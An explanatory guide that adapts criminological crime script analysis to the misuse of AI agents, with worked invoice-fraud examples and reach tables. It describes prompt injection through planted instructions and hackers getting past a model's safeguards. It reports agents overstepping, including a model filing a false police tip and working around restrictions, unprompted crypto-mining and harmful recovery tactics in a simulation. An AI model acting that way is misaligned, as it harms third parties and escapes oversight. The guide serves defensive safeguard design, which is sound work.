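# Using crime script analysis to design safeguards for AI agents

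## Crime scripts, criminal opportunity and AI agents

Criminologists use crime script analysis to study how people commit a particular offence. They write the offence out as a sequence of steps, from preparation to aftermath, and look for steps that somebody could block. They first used it in the 1990s on offences such as car theft and robbery, and have since applied it to online fraud, wildlife trafficking and the trade in stolen data. The method also suits the misuse of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. An agent may supply only one step of an offence, so it helps to know what the steps are.

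*Successful police problem-solving*, a practice guide for British police, splits the theft of lead from church roofs into eleven steps, following a 2014 study by Price, Sidebottom and Tilley. The thief picks a church, finds tools and transport, gets onto the roof, strips the lead, lowers it and drives off. The thief then finds a scrap dealer who will buy the lead, takes the money and leaves. The guide lists a possible obstacle for each step. The parish can lock away the ladders and bins that make the roof easy to climb. Neighbours can report people in the churchyard at odd hours. Police can check that scrap dealers ask sellers for identification and refuse to pay cash.

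These measures don't require knowing who the thief is, because a thief who cannot sell the lead gains little from stealing it. Almost anyone with a van could be the thief, whereas scrap yards are few, have fixed addresses and already have a legal duty to keep records.

### Cornish's proposal

Derek Cornish introduced crime script analysis in 1994 in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. Situational crime prevention means changing the immediate circumstances that make crime easy, safe, rewarding or excusable, or that provoke it. It already had successes by then, but the people designing its measures knew something about how offenders choose a target and much less about what happens before and after, so they aimed their measures at that choice. In cases of professional car theft, police paid more attention to how thieves disguise stolen cars, which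 helps with detection, than to facts that might have helped prevent the theft.

Cornish found a remedy in cognitive science. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who were building computer simulations of how people understand text, proposed that people store familiar routines as "scripts". In their favourite example, a restaurant customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Each step makes the next one possible, and anyone who knows the script can fill in the parts that a story leaves out. The script also has variants, which they called tracks. In a fast-food restaurant, for example, the customer pays before eating.

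Offenders also follow routines. An experienced car thief runs through a practised sequence without much deliberation, which is one reason crimes can look more impulsive than they are. A crime script therefore has the same parts as the restaurant script. Its scenes are the stages of the offence, each with its own purpose, roles, props and location. The roles include victims and bystanders as well as offenders, and many people take part unwillingly or unknowingly. The props are the things the offence needs, such as a car. Each scene is made up of actions, often with more than one path through them.

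Scripts come at several levels of generality. Cornish starts with theft of property (a "metascript"), then narrows to robbery (a "protoscript"), robbery from the person (a script in the narrow sense) and subway mugging (a "track", or one specific way of committing an offence). The analyst should work at the level of the track, starting from a real instance and generalising slowly, because crimes with the same legal name may have little in common. Ronald Clarke and John Eck's police manual, *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (2016), lists eleven crimes that a police department might file under "auto crime". An immobiliser, which stops a car from starting without its key, defeats most joyriders but does nothing against a carjacker who makes the driver hand the key over. It probably also does little against gangs that export stolen cars, where port controls look more promising.

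The universal script is at the top of the hierarchy and lists general functions that an analyst can apply to any offence. *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019) gives its nine functions in order. The table applies them to a simple case, in which an employee pays invoices from a customer account they made up.

| Function | What happens | The false invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The offender gets ready, often away from the scene | Gains a position in the organisation |
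| Entry | The offender enters the setting | Comes to work as usual |
| Pre-condition | The offender waits for the right conditions, or creates them | Waits until colleagues are out |
| Instrumental pre-condition | The offender secures what the act depends on | Reaches a colleague's computer |
| Instrumental initiation | The offender makes the first move | Opens the accounts program |
| Instrumental actualization | The offender carries the move through | Sets up the false account |
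| Doing | The offender commits the main act | Approves the invoices |
| Post-condition | The offender deals with the immediate aftermath | Closes the program |
| Exit | The offender leaves | Leaves the office |

A fixed list of functions helps an analyst notice what an account of a crime leaves out. Offenders may skip over the preparations, and an analyst with nine functions to fill in will see the gap and ask about it. However, the labels are clumsy, and the three "instrumental" functions are hard to tell apart. The labels fit online offences even less well. Hutchings and Pastrana studied a fraud in which offenders use stolen images to pose as someone else and sell fake sexual encounters. They drew on 6,519 forum posts from 297 discussion threads in which offenders taught one another the business. They filed obtaining the images under "entry", although it involves no physical entry. The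 functions are best treated as prompts, and an analyst can merge them where the distinctions don't help. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, which simplifies Cornish's account of joyriding for police use, has only seven stages. Taking the car is one of them, and the others also offer chances to intervene, from barriers at the car park entrance to surveillance of the waste ground where joyriders abandon cars.

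A crime script is also looser than the word "script" suggests. Restaurants help their customers through the meal, while offenders work in hostile surroundings and have to improvise. Cornish illustrates this with "ringing", in which professionals steal a car, disguise it and sell it on. After the preparations, the crime has at least five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. With just two ways to carry out each scene, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes to the same result. Many of these will not work in practice, and a few tried combinations become the regular tracks.

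If a safeguard blocks only one of the two ways to carry out a scene, 16 routes stay open and offenders may switch to one of them, which criminologists call displacement. Blocking both ways closes every route. It is therefore more useful for a designer to block a scene with few alternatives than one with many, even if the second looks more dramatic.

Cornish offered the script as a metaphor and made no claim about how offenders think. Some later work measures the sequence. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a project on detecting scams with a language model, labels each of a scammer's statements by intent and counts how often one intent follows another. It then compares that count with the number expected if order did not matter. A large surplus suggests a scripted move, while a small one suggests improvisation. The researchers used these sequences to build a dataset for training the model to draw inferences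 from part of a conversation, and added an equal number of harmless conversations in which a real police officer issues a summons.

### Offenders, opportunities and the people who can step in

Scripts fit naturally with the rational choice view of offenders, which assumes less rationality than its name implies. Felson and Clarke (1998) explain in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* that people commit crimes to benefit themselves, and that they first weigh a few of the pros and cons, if only for a moment and with poor information. They pay more attention to the risk of being stopped on the spot than to eventual punishment. In a story from the 2016 police manual, the British researcher Martin Gill asked an experienced offender in prison whether he had expected to be caught. The man thought it a stupid question, since he would hardly have committed the crime if he had. On this view, an obstacle that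 offenders can see at the scene should deter them more than a heavier sentence later.

Routine activity theory, published by Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson in 1979, explains how opportunities for crime arise. A predatory crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet in time and place, with no capable guardian present. The theory takes the likely offender as given and examines the other conditions. Crime can therefore rise without any increase in offenders, because there are more targets or fewer people watching them. Felson and Clarke explain the rise in burglary in the 1960s and 1970s this way. More women went out to paid work, so more homes were empty during the day, and household goods became light enough to carry off. They add that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

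That last correlation is striking but weak evidence, because much else changed over the same decades. Experiments can better isolate the effect of opportunity, but they deal with petty wrongdoing. In the 1920s, American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins, and only a few children resisted every temptation. For serious crime, *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* cites a comparison of Seattle with Vancouver, which restricted handguns more tightly, from 1980 to 1986. The two cities had similar rates of assault and of killings without guns, but the risk of being murdered with a handgun was five times as high in Seattle. The cities may have differed in ways the study didn't control for, but it is hard to explain that pattern by saying that people in Seattle were more violent.

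The same manual names three kinds of people who can prevent an offence, one for each element of the theory:

- A **handler** restrains the offender. Handlers know the offender well enough to have some influence, as parents, friends, spouses and probation officers do.
- A **guardian** protects the target. Police and security guards count, but the guardian is usually an ordinary person, such as a neighbour or co-worker, whose presence is enough to put an offender off.
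- A **place manager** controls the setting. Bus drivers, landlords and bar owners all do this as part of their jobs.

The pattern of repeated crimes can suggest whether a handler, a guardian or a place manager is missing. John Eck and William Spelman distinguish offenders who attack different targets in different places, where handlers have failed, from victims whom different offenders attack repeatedly, where guardians have failed. When different offenders and victims keep meeting at one address, the place manager is the person to talk to. Most real problems combine these patterns. In the church example, the neighbours are guardians, and the scrap dealer manages the place where the thief sells the lead.

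A place need not be physical. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem Analysis Triangle* includes cyberspace and the telephone among the places where incidents cluster. A company that runs an online marketplace or a messaging service can therefore be a place manager in much the same sense as a landlord, though it may have millions of users.

The measures these people can take fall under five aims of situational prevention. They can raise the effort an offence takes, for example by fitting buses with security screens that make it harder to rob the driver. They can raise the risk, and *Successful police problem-solving* gives the example of well-advertised cameras in car parks. They can cut the reward, as shops do with tags that release dye onto stolen clothes. They can reduce provocation, for example by putting a marshal in charge of a bad-tempered taxi queue. They can also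 remove excuses, for example by making a tax form easy to fill in, so that it is harder to plead confusion. Felson and Clarke listed only four of these aims in 1998. Criminologists added provocation later, when they gave more weight to precipitators, the features of a situation that prompt or pressure someone to offend. They have since divided the five aims into 25 techniques.

### AI agents and their reach

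An AI agent takes some actions itself, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions leaves them all to its user. For a crime script, the important property of an agent is its reach, meaning the data, messages, accounts, money, devices or people it can affect. Two agents running on the same AI model can have completely different reach, depending on what their users have connected them to.

Digital reach is the most familiar kind. Rerun's *AI Employees That Run on Your ChatGPT or Claude Plan* advertises agents that work with a business's email, calendar and payment accounts. Such an agent could read a customer's complaint, refund the money and book a call.

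An agent can also act physically through connected devices. An agent linked to a home's heating and front-door lock can warm the house before the family gets home or let a plumber in. Crime scripts can accommodate this. *Incidents Are Meant for Learning, Not Repeating* (2019) adapts them to systems that join software to physical equipment, such as smart buildings, by explicitly adding the software components to the script. It also orders the scenes only partially, so two scenes need no fixed sequence if neither depends on the other.

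The third kind of reach is through a hired person. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the front page of an online marketplace, invites AI agents and other customers to pay someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event. A tasker is a person who takes on such a job through a platform, for an agent or its user. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, a figure that counts people who have signed up, whether or not they have ever done a job. In *Hire a human*, an October report for the newspaper El País, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes the platform's success as symbolic for now. One of the platform's taskers stood in the centre of Budapest with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job".

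As of late 2026, agents can often complete computer work that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a user has given them access, they can also send messages, use accounts and make payments. They can operate connected devices and offer people money to run errands, though such hiring is still rare.

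## How an AI agent becomes part of an offence

In the earlier example, an employee pays invoices from a made-up customer account. If the firm used an AI agent to pay its bills, the employee could tell the agent to pay a false invoice. Even if every employee were honest, a stranger could cause the same loss by sending the firm an invoice that contains instructions to the agent, and stricter checks on staff would not prevent this.

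Before writing a script, an analyst should ask how the agent becomes part of the offence, because this determines who knows what is happening and therefore who could stop it. Five routes cover most cases, and one offence can involve several.

| Route | How the firm loses its money | Who knows the purpose | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | An employee tells the agent to pay an invented bill | The user, and anyone who sees the request | The agent's provider |
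| Hidden purpose | The employee passes the bill off as genuine, or splits the job into routine steps | The user | Anyone who can see several of the steps together |
| Planted instructions | An outsider sends a document containing orders to the agent | The outsider | The developer, and whoever decided what the agent may read and do |
| Overstepping | A manager asks the agent to clear a backlog, and it approves bills that nobody has checked | Nobody | Whoever sets the agent's permissions, and the people it deals with |
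| Unwitting helpers | The agent pays a stranger to collect goods bought with the firm's money | Perhaps the user, but not the helper | The hiring platform, the payment company and the helper |

### Open requests and hidden purposes

Much of the evidence on open requests comes from chatbots. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) collects several cases. In December 2021 a man told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. He later entered royal grounds with a crossbow, where police arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, researchers posed as users planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses.

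An agent could go further and carry out some of the steps, but it usually works through a provider that can see the request. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn users it suspects of breaking the rules, or limit or end their access, and its products can also block a response. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also provide for loss of access. Krook points out that the user's own prompts may later serve as evidence. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision, so there may be nobody to refuse the request or keep a record of it.

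These rules give malicious users a reason to hide their intentions. In November 2025 Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had got past the safeguards of its model Claude and used it against about thirty targets, succeeding in a small number of cases. By Krook's account, Claude did most of the work that would otherwise have taken a team of human hackers. This is probably the clearest case so far of an agent carrying out an offence for malicious users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes later cases in which state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts, and it mentions new patterns of misuse in surveillance.

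Good evidence about users who split a job into parts is harder to find, because each part looks like ordinary work. A provider can check whether a user's requests are harmful in combination, but it sees only what passes through its own service, and a bank, employer or hiring platform may hold the missing information.

### Planted instructions

A language model receives its user's request and the email or web page it is reading as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. An outsider can exploit this by putting instructions where the agent will read them, which researchers call prompt injection. In this case the user is a victim, and may not discover the attack until their money is gone.

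Researchers have shown that such attacks work against real applications, but there is less evidence that they have been used to commit crimes through hired people. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied 303 job listings on the RentAHuman marketplace. They saw no example of a hijacked agent posting jobs there, so they treat the threat as theoretical. But a listing from a hijacked agent might look like any other, so the lack of examples is only weak reassurance.

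When someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, screening the user's request doesn't help much, because there is nothing wrong with the request. The developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, with imperfect results. Whoever sets up the agent can also avoid giving it a dangerous combination of powers. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers and makes payments should need a person's approval before it pays a new recipient.

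### Agents that overstep

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had also taken unintended actions on other real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 report, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

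The threat of prosecution might deter a person from sending the police a false tip, but here Claude sent it, so there was no such person to deter. The police site's handling of the tip limited the damage well before Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which restricted what the agents could reach without requiring anyone to work out why Claude had sent the tip.

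Other evidence of agents overstepping varies in quality. Krook cites an agent at Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency during its training without being instructed to. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in security tests at the UK AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with some normal protections off. The case of an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer is less certain, because a person may have directed the agent.

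In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) studied what might lead an agent to take part in an offence by giving agents simulated businesses to run and telling them to make money. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often. The ways to recover were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web. Because this was a simulation with those options within reach, it can't show how often a real business would get into such trouble. But it suggests that an owner should pay attention when an agent starts failing at a lawful goal, and should give it an acceptable way to report failure.

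### Tool, target or offender

Criminologists have mostly treated AI as something people use. In 2021, Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas proposed a broader division: crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. The first category includes using AI to run a scam, and the second includes corrupting a system's training data. The third involves a system that acts with some autonomy, as when a program bought illegal goods online in a case from 2015. Overstepping belongs under crimes by AI, if it breaks the criminal law at all. Planted instructions involve crimes both against and with AI, since the outsider attacks the agent to use it against someone else.

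Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, finds these categories useful but thinks most of the literature still treats people as the organisers. The paper focuses mainly on agents that interact with one another. Pricing programs have already colluded, and groups of agents may develop behaviour that nobody programmed and that is hard to trace or explain. Campedelli therefore wants criminologists to study agents as participants in society and to test whether theories developed for human offenders still apply when agents interact.

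The paper also distinguishes between deviant, unlawful and criminal behaviour, which people often confuse. Deviant behaviour departs from technical, social or ethical expectations. Unlawful behaviour breaks a legal rule or a contract, and criminal behaviour breaks the criminal law in particular. Two agents that distort prices in an online market might be deviant without doing anything illegal.

Lemieux and Abouzeid use "deviant" to describe the 18 incidents they examine, nearly all from 2026. They avoid "criminal" because the word implies intent and guilt, which they don't think these systems have. They also dislike "misaligned", the developers' own term, because they think it keeps attention on the model and leaves out the websites, platforms and victims that were also involved. By their definition, a deviant agent is one that departed from a rule somebody held, and the analyst has to specify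 whose rule it was.

An analyst can often establish what an agent did without knowing why, which limits what a crime script can safely say about the agent's reasons. Anthropic at first blamed a set of incidents in its security tests mainly on a faulty set-up, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. An analyst who had written "the agent thought it was a game" in a script would have had to remove it, although the facts about which systems the models had entered were unchanged.

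Opportunity theories don't depend on the offender's motive, so Lemieux and Abouzeid can use them to identify who could have intervened. But their incidents are a poor guide to how often such events occur, because nearly all of them became known only when somebody noticed them and chose to publish.

In most offences a person still supplies the goal, so an ordinary crime script with an agent in one or two scenes is enough. Campedelli's programme is more useful for cases like collusion, where there may be no human plan to script.

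### Helpers who don't know the purpose

Krook argues that AI agents can already get physical work done by hiring people, whereas many researchers have assumed they would need advanced robots first. An agent with a payment card and an account on a labour platform can hire a tasker to drive, carry things and report what a place smells like. The tasker may see only one errand and not know what it is for.

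RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, makes this kind of hiring easy. An agent can search for workers, book them and pay them from a digital wallet, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. In one listing that Krook quotes, an agent advertised for someone to meet its user, David, at the door of a Barcelona club and hand him a cold Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar describe what seems to be the same listing as a "complete API-to-physical-world pipeline", meaning that software could arrange the whole delivery. This delivery was harmless, but the process would be much the same for a harmful one.

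Their wider findings are more worrying, though they concern people more than agents. Of the 303 listings, 99 came through software connections and the rest through the ordinary website. Some of the 99 may have come from agents acting alone, but a person could have been behind any of them. Workers could hardly tell, because the platform labelled 300 of the 303 customers as human. Some listings were for creating accounts in bulk or impersonating someone in job interviews. One was for finding a named individual in San Francisco and approaching them in person. Mehta and Deshkumar report directly observing threats from malicious people, but they have only suggestive evidence of agents pursuing goals that nobody approved.

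Abuse of this kind predates AI agents. The same paper cites earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts. RentAHuman's customers had filled very few of the 12,049 places they advertised.

Agents can advertise physical jobs, people will apply, and some customers want help with fraud. An agent that organises a crime through workers who don't know about it is still a projection, and neither Krook nor Mehta and Deshkumar report a case. By July the jobs were still mostly small and odd. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, mentions checking that a shop exists and watering a tree that looked dry. The lawyer also imagines an agent that divides the surveillance of one person among strangers, none of whom sees the whole job. Agents already have the abilities this would require.

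The marketplace is the obvious place manager. It can see all of a customer's listings at once, and RentAHuman holds the payment until the customer approves the work, so it has time to ask questions. Mehta and Deshkumar found no basic screening of listings in February. They tested seven simple rules on their sample and flagged 52 listings, 51 of them abusive. Because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, the rules would probably do worse on new ones, but even a rough filter looks better than none. RentAHuman is able to screen, since it told the lawyer in JURIST, who signed up from Iran, that paid jobs were unavailable there.

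Other marketplaces at least have written rules. Claw Earn's *Content & Acceptable Use Policy* bans fraud, threats, stalking and the publication of private information. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bans tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others, and the company can suspend accounts. Rules like these work best when the purpose of a task is clear from its listing. Among AI providers, Anthropic added controls in November for uses in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously.

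### Who would be liable

English law has a principle for people who commit crimes without knowing it. Krook illustrates it with an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder even though his wife had given the child the apple, and she was an "innocent agent". A tasker who knows nothing of the crime would be one too, and responsibility would pass up the chain to whoever set the act in motion. The tasker loses this protection if they know the essential facts, and perhaps also if they deliberately avoid finding out.

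The difficulty comes when there is no guilty person further up, or when nobody can find them. The paper opens with three scenarios of this kind:

- A user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime in pursuit of it.
- The user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they intended.
- A user instructs a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire taskers who each know little.

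Krook later adds an identifiable user who sets out to commit a crime, and a group of users acting together. For each of the five scenarios, the paper considers the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the tasker, giving 20 combinations. Liability is clear in only one of them, the user who set out to commit the crime. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the combinations concern the agent itself, which the law can't prosecute in any scenario, and the one clear case may be the most common in practice.

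The gap does exist for overstepping, however, and Krook proposes several ways to close it. Users and taskers would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would become an offence. One precedent is Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous liable for the harm it does. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to society at large, much as chemical manufacturers are for pollution. A court could also infer a company's recklessness from its policies and practices. Krook rejects punishing agents themselves because a user could open a new account and start again.

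Strict liability for taskers is much harder to defend than the proposals for users and developers, who can change what the agent is able to do. Someone who earns ten dollars for photographing a building can't investigate why the customer wants the picture, and the threat of prosecution won't help them learn what the listing leaves out. Krook proposes no comparable duty for the marketplace, which has far more information and would be easier to regulate.

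### Listing an agent's reach

In all five routes, an agent can supply only the steps within its reach, so it helps to list each thing the agent can affect before writing a script. The form below does this, with one row per item, for an imaginary household assistant that helps two parents with shopping, messages and repairs.

| Reach | What the assistant can do | What needs a parent's approval | Who might notice misuse |
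|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Read the family's calendar, contacts and delivery history | Nothing | Possibly nobody |
| Messages | Send email in the parents' names and fill in forms on public websites | Email to anyone outside the contact list | The recipient |
| Accounts | Order from one supermarket and one online shop | A new delivery address | The shop, or a parent reading the receipts |
| Money | Spend up to £50 a week from a prepaid card | Anything above the limit | The card company |
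| Devices | Set the heating and unlock the front door | Unlocking the door | Anyone at home |
| People | Book cleaners and plumbers through one platform | Any worker the family hasn't used before | The platform, the worker or a neighbour |

The entries should record what the assistant can do, regardless of its instructions. They should also be read together. A calendar shows when the house is empty, which matters more if the same agent can open the door. This household's approval rules are fairly strict about money and the lock, but the assistant can fill in web forms without asking anyone, and that may be all the access an agent needs to send the police a false tip.

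## Writing the script of an offence

An analyst can use a list of what an agent can reach to see what the agent could do for an offender. The analyst needs a script to find out which of those things an offence requires, and two people working from the same evidence can write very different scripts. Hashem Dehghanniri tested this for a doctoral thesis, *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, by showing 21 Dutch security students the same silent, 33-second CCTV film of an armed robbery at a corner shop. The students had just had 25 minutes of training, and the film played on a loop while they wrote.

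The students recorded 40 different steps in total, but only five appeared in more than half the scripts: the robber enters, threatens the staff, orders them to fill a bag with cash, takes the bag and leaves. Nineteen appeared in only one script each. Few students mentioned a customer who left before the robber came in, though this probably affected the robber's timing. The robber threatened the staff more than once, but very few students recorded more than one threat. The first threat was probably meant to get the money and the last to stop anyone following, so a shop might need different measures against each.

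These were beginners, mostly working in a second language, and experienced analysts might agree more, but they are rare. The thesis includes a systematic review of the field, which Dehghanniri and Borrion (2021) published in a journal as *Crime scripting*. The thesis version covers 289 publications from 1994 to 2016, and 73% of the 341 people who wrote them had written only one. Sixty-one of the publications contain a total of 100 original scripts. Most of these scripts followed no recognised method, and eleven of the 61 publications gave no information about their data. Dehghanniri found no attempt to test whether writing a script leads to better prevention than working without one.

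In an earlier paper, *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method*, Dehghanniri and Borrion drew on 83 studies, each describing some part of the scripting process, to build a "lifecycle" for scripts. It has eight stages: define the problem, decide what information the script needs, choose sources, check the data, extract the information, pick a format, organise the material and evaluate the result. Analysts can skip or repeat stages. No scripting study had explicitly included the first stage, so they took it from software engineering. None of the studies had explicitly covered the last stage either. The procedure below follows roughly the same order, with more attention to the beginning and end.

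### Choosing the offence and its track

The analyst starts by choosing one offence and one track. "Invoice fraud" is too broad, since an employee and an outsider would commit it differently. A workable track would be one in which an outsider sends a false invoice, in the name of a real supplier, to a firm that uses an AI agent to approve its bills.

The analyst should also write down what the script is for. A script for designing a safeguard may need more detail than one for estimating how likely the offence is. The purpose influences what people notice. In a second experiment, Dehghanniri asked participants to script the theft of a bank card and told some of them how the script would be used. Those who were told tended to include what seemed relevant to that use and leave out other things. This keeps a script short, but anyone reusing it for another purpose should go back to the original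 accounts.

Many scripts involving AI agents will be partly hypothetical. In *From storytelling to scripting*, Borrion, Ekblom and colleagues (2026) distinguish between scripts of crimes that people have committed or attempted, crimes they are planning, and crimes that could happen. For the invoice track, an analyst might have real cases for most of the scenes but only a hypothesis about how the agent would behave, and should make clear to the reader which parts are hypothetical.

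### Gathering accounts

No source covers the whole of an offence. The table compares seven that an analyst might use.

| Source | What it is good for | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Court files | Detailed accounts that both sides have had a chance to challenge | They leave out offenders who escaped arrest or prosecution |
| Police records | Larger numbers, including unsolved cases | They miss unreported crimes, and officers record what their forms ask for |
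| Victims | Contact with the offender, and what aroused suspicion | Victims rarely see the preparations, and embarrassed victims may not come forward |
| Offenders | Preparations, decisions and reasons for giving up | Researchers mostly find them in prison, and they may boast or make excuses |
| Online forums | Current methods, including those of people the police never caught | Sellers exaggerate, and skilled offenders may keep quiet |
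| AI providers' misuse reports | What users asked for, sometimes over many conversations | They cover only misuse that the provider detected and chose to publish |
| Test transcripts | What an agent did under known conditions | Testers choose the task, and the results depend on the prompt, the tools and the model |

Over-representing offenders who were caught can badly distort a script. Suppose 900 of 1,000 frauds use a method that leads to prosecution 1% of the time, and the other 100 use a method that leads to prosecution 20% of the time. Court files would then contain nine cases of the common method and 20 of the rare one. An analyst who relied on those files would mistake the rare method for the typical one, and might design a safeguard against the offenders whom the police were already catching.

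Court files can still be the best source available. *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse* (O'Hara, Ko and colleagues, 2020) used the transcripts of 18 prosecutions in New Zealand to study people who share intimate images for revenge. Such transcripts can contain a lot of detail about decisions that no statistic would record, but they can't show how common each method is.

Adding a second source helps only if it has a different bias. Prison interviews, like court files, cover offenders who were caught, whereas victims and forums can provide information about those still at large. Court files may also over-represent AI agents whose providers keep records, because prosecutors will probably find it easier to build cases around them than around agents running on open-weight models.

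Lukmanjaya and colleagues (2026) describe police records as a mixture of fixed fields, such as the date and type of crime, and free text that gives the context and the order of events. Someone writing a crime script mostly needs the free text. If the form has no field for an AI agent's involvement, the agent will appear only in the free text, and only if the officer knew about it.

Test transcripts are plentiful and precise, but *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) warns that a model's refusal of a single prompt gives incomplete information about what the model can do and may not reflect how people use it. The paper therefore tests models over several exchanges. It also describes an earlier experiment in which six models wrote phishing emails that deceived 11% of the older volunteers who took part. That result is useful evidence about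 one scene, the writing of the message, but an analyst would need other sources for how offenders find their victims and collect the money.

### From accounts to scenes

The next step is to list the scenes. The nine functions of the universal script can serve as prompts, as can a simpler scheme by Lisa Tompson and Spencer Chainey with four headings: preparation, pre-activity, activity and post-activity. Borrion and colleagues think the simpler scheme is easier to learn but makes it easier to miss things, because it sorts actions only by when they happen and not by their purpose.

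They also found little theoretical basis for using either nine functions or four. The psychologists who devised the nine split one stage into three because they needed ten scripts of equal length for an experiment about everyday activities, such as cashing a cheque and pitching a tent. Tompson and Chainey cut the nine to four because there was little information about illegal waste, their subject.

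A rule from the same paper is more useful than a fixed number of steps. Each step should take the world from one situation to another. In the invoice track, a step might begin with the invoice in the accounts inbox and end with it on the list of bills to pay. If the analyst can't describe the situations before and after, the step is still too vague. For example, "the offender gets paid" would cover both the firm's approval of the invoice and the bank's transfer of the money. Different people could stop each of these, and a single step would hide that. If the analyst knows that a step exists but has no information about it, the script should include the step and mark the gap.

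The form below shows what to record, using one scene from the invoice track at an imaginary firm.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scene | The firm approves the invoice |
| Purpose | To get the false invoice onto the list of bills to pay |
| Actors | The firm's agent, and an accounts clerk if the agent asks for help |
| Tools | The invoice and the firm's list of suppliers |
| Setting | The accounts system |
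| Preconditions | The firm buys from the real supplier, and the agent can approve small bills alone |
| Alternatives | A clerk approves the invoice by hand |
| Who could interrupt | The clerk, the real supplier, or whoever sets the agent's limits |
| Evidence | Past frauds for the clerk's part, a hypothesis for the agent's |

When an offence takes place on computers, tools and settings can be hard to separate. Madarie, Weulen Kranenbarg and de Poot (2024), in *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting*, give the example of Telegram, a messaging app that offenders use both as a tool and as a place to meet. For prevention, it makes sense to record something as a setting whenever somebody manages it, because that person may be able to step in. An AI agent could also count as either a tool or an actor. Borrion and colleagues allow actors to be machines, which seems right for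 an agent that chooses its own next action.

The alternatives are different ways of getting the same result within a scene. *Love as Bait*, a review and script of online romance scams, calls them "equifinal actions". Because they multiply quickly, the analyst should record only those that offenders are known to use or that an agent would make much easier. Each entry should state what the offender must do, such as imitate a supplier, without explaining how to do it well, since the analyst doesn't need that detail to choose a safeguard.

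### Branches and loops

Few offences follow a single straight sequence, but a table makes them look as if they do. Madarie and colleagues suggest using a type of diagram from software engineering instead. A diamond marks a decision, and each arrow leaving it is labelled with the condition for taking that path. A thick bar marks where two actions start to run at the same time, and another marks where both must be complete before the next step can begin.

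In the invoice track, one diamond would mark the point where the agent compares the bank details on the invoice with those on file. If they match, the agent approves the bill, and if they differ, it asks the clerk. A second diamond follows, because the clerk may telephone the supplier or approve the bill without checking. If the firm rejects the invoice, the offender can give up or go back to the first scene and choose another firm. That loop is worth drawing because a safeguard that stops nine attempts in ten may achieve little if the offender can try again with almost no effort or expense.

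Borrion and colleagues propose eight principles, which assume a single offender carrying out a simple sequence. They acknowledge that the principles may need changing for scripts with branches, loops or several actors. Offences involving an agent will often have all three. One remedy they suggest is parallel columns for different kinds of activity, such as physical action and communication. An analyst could also give the offender, the agent and the firm a column each.

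### Checking and revising the draft

Ideally two people would write the script separately and then compare drafts. People agree much more easily on what a finished script contains than on what to put in it. When two researchers classified the steps in the 21 robbery scripts, for example, they differed on only 4% of their entries. Most omissions will therefore turn up when the two writers compare their drafts.

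People who know the offence should then read the script. For the invoice track, they might include an accounts clerk, a supplier whose name somebody has misused, a fraud investigator and, if possible, a former offender. The analyst should be able to show where each step came from and why it is there. Dehghanniri points to a step in one of Cornish's car theft scripts, "Choose older Cortina", which has no obvious connection with prevention. The offender may have picked that model because it was easy to steal or because it was common, and a designer would need to know which.

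One group of researchers checked their script of child sex trafficking by basing a brainstorming session about possible measures on it. The session produced ideas, but without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the script had helped. A company could easily run a better test. It could give the script to one group of staff and only the case files to another, ask both for safeguards, and have someone judge the results without knowing which group produced them.

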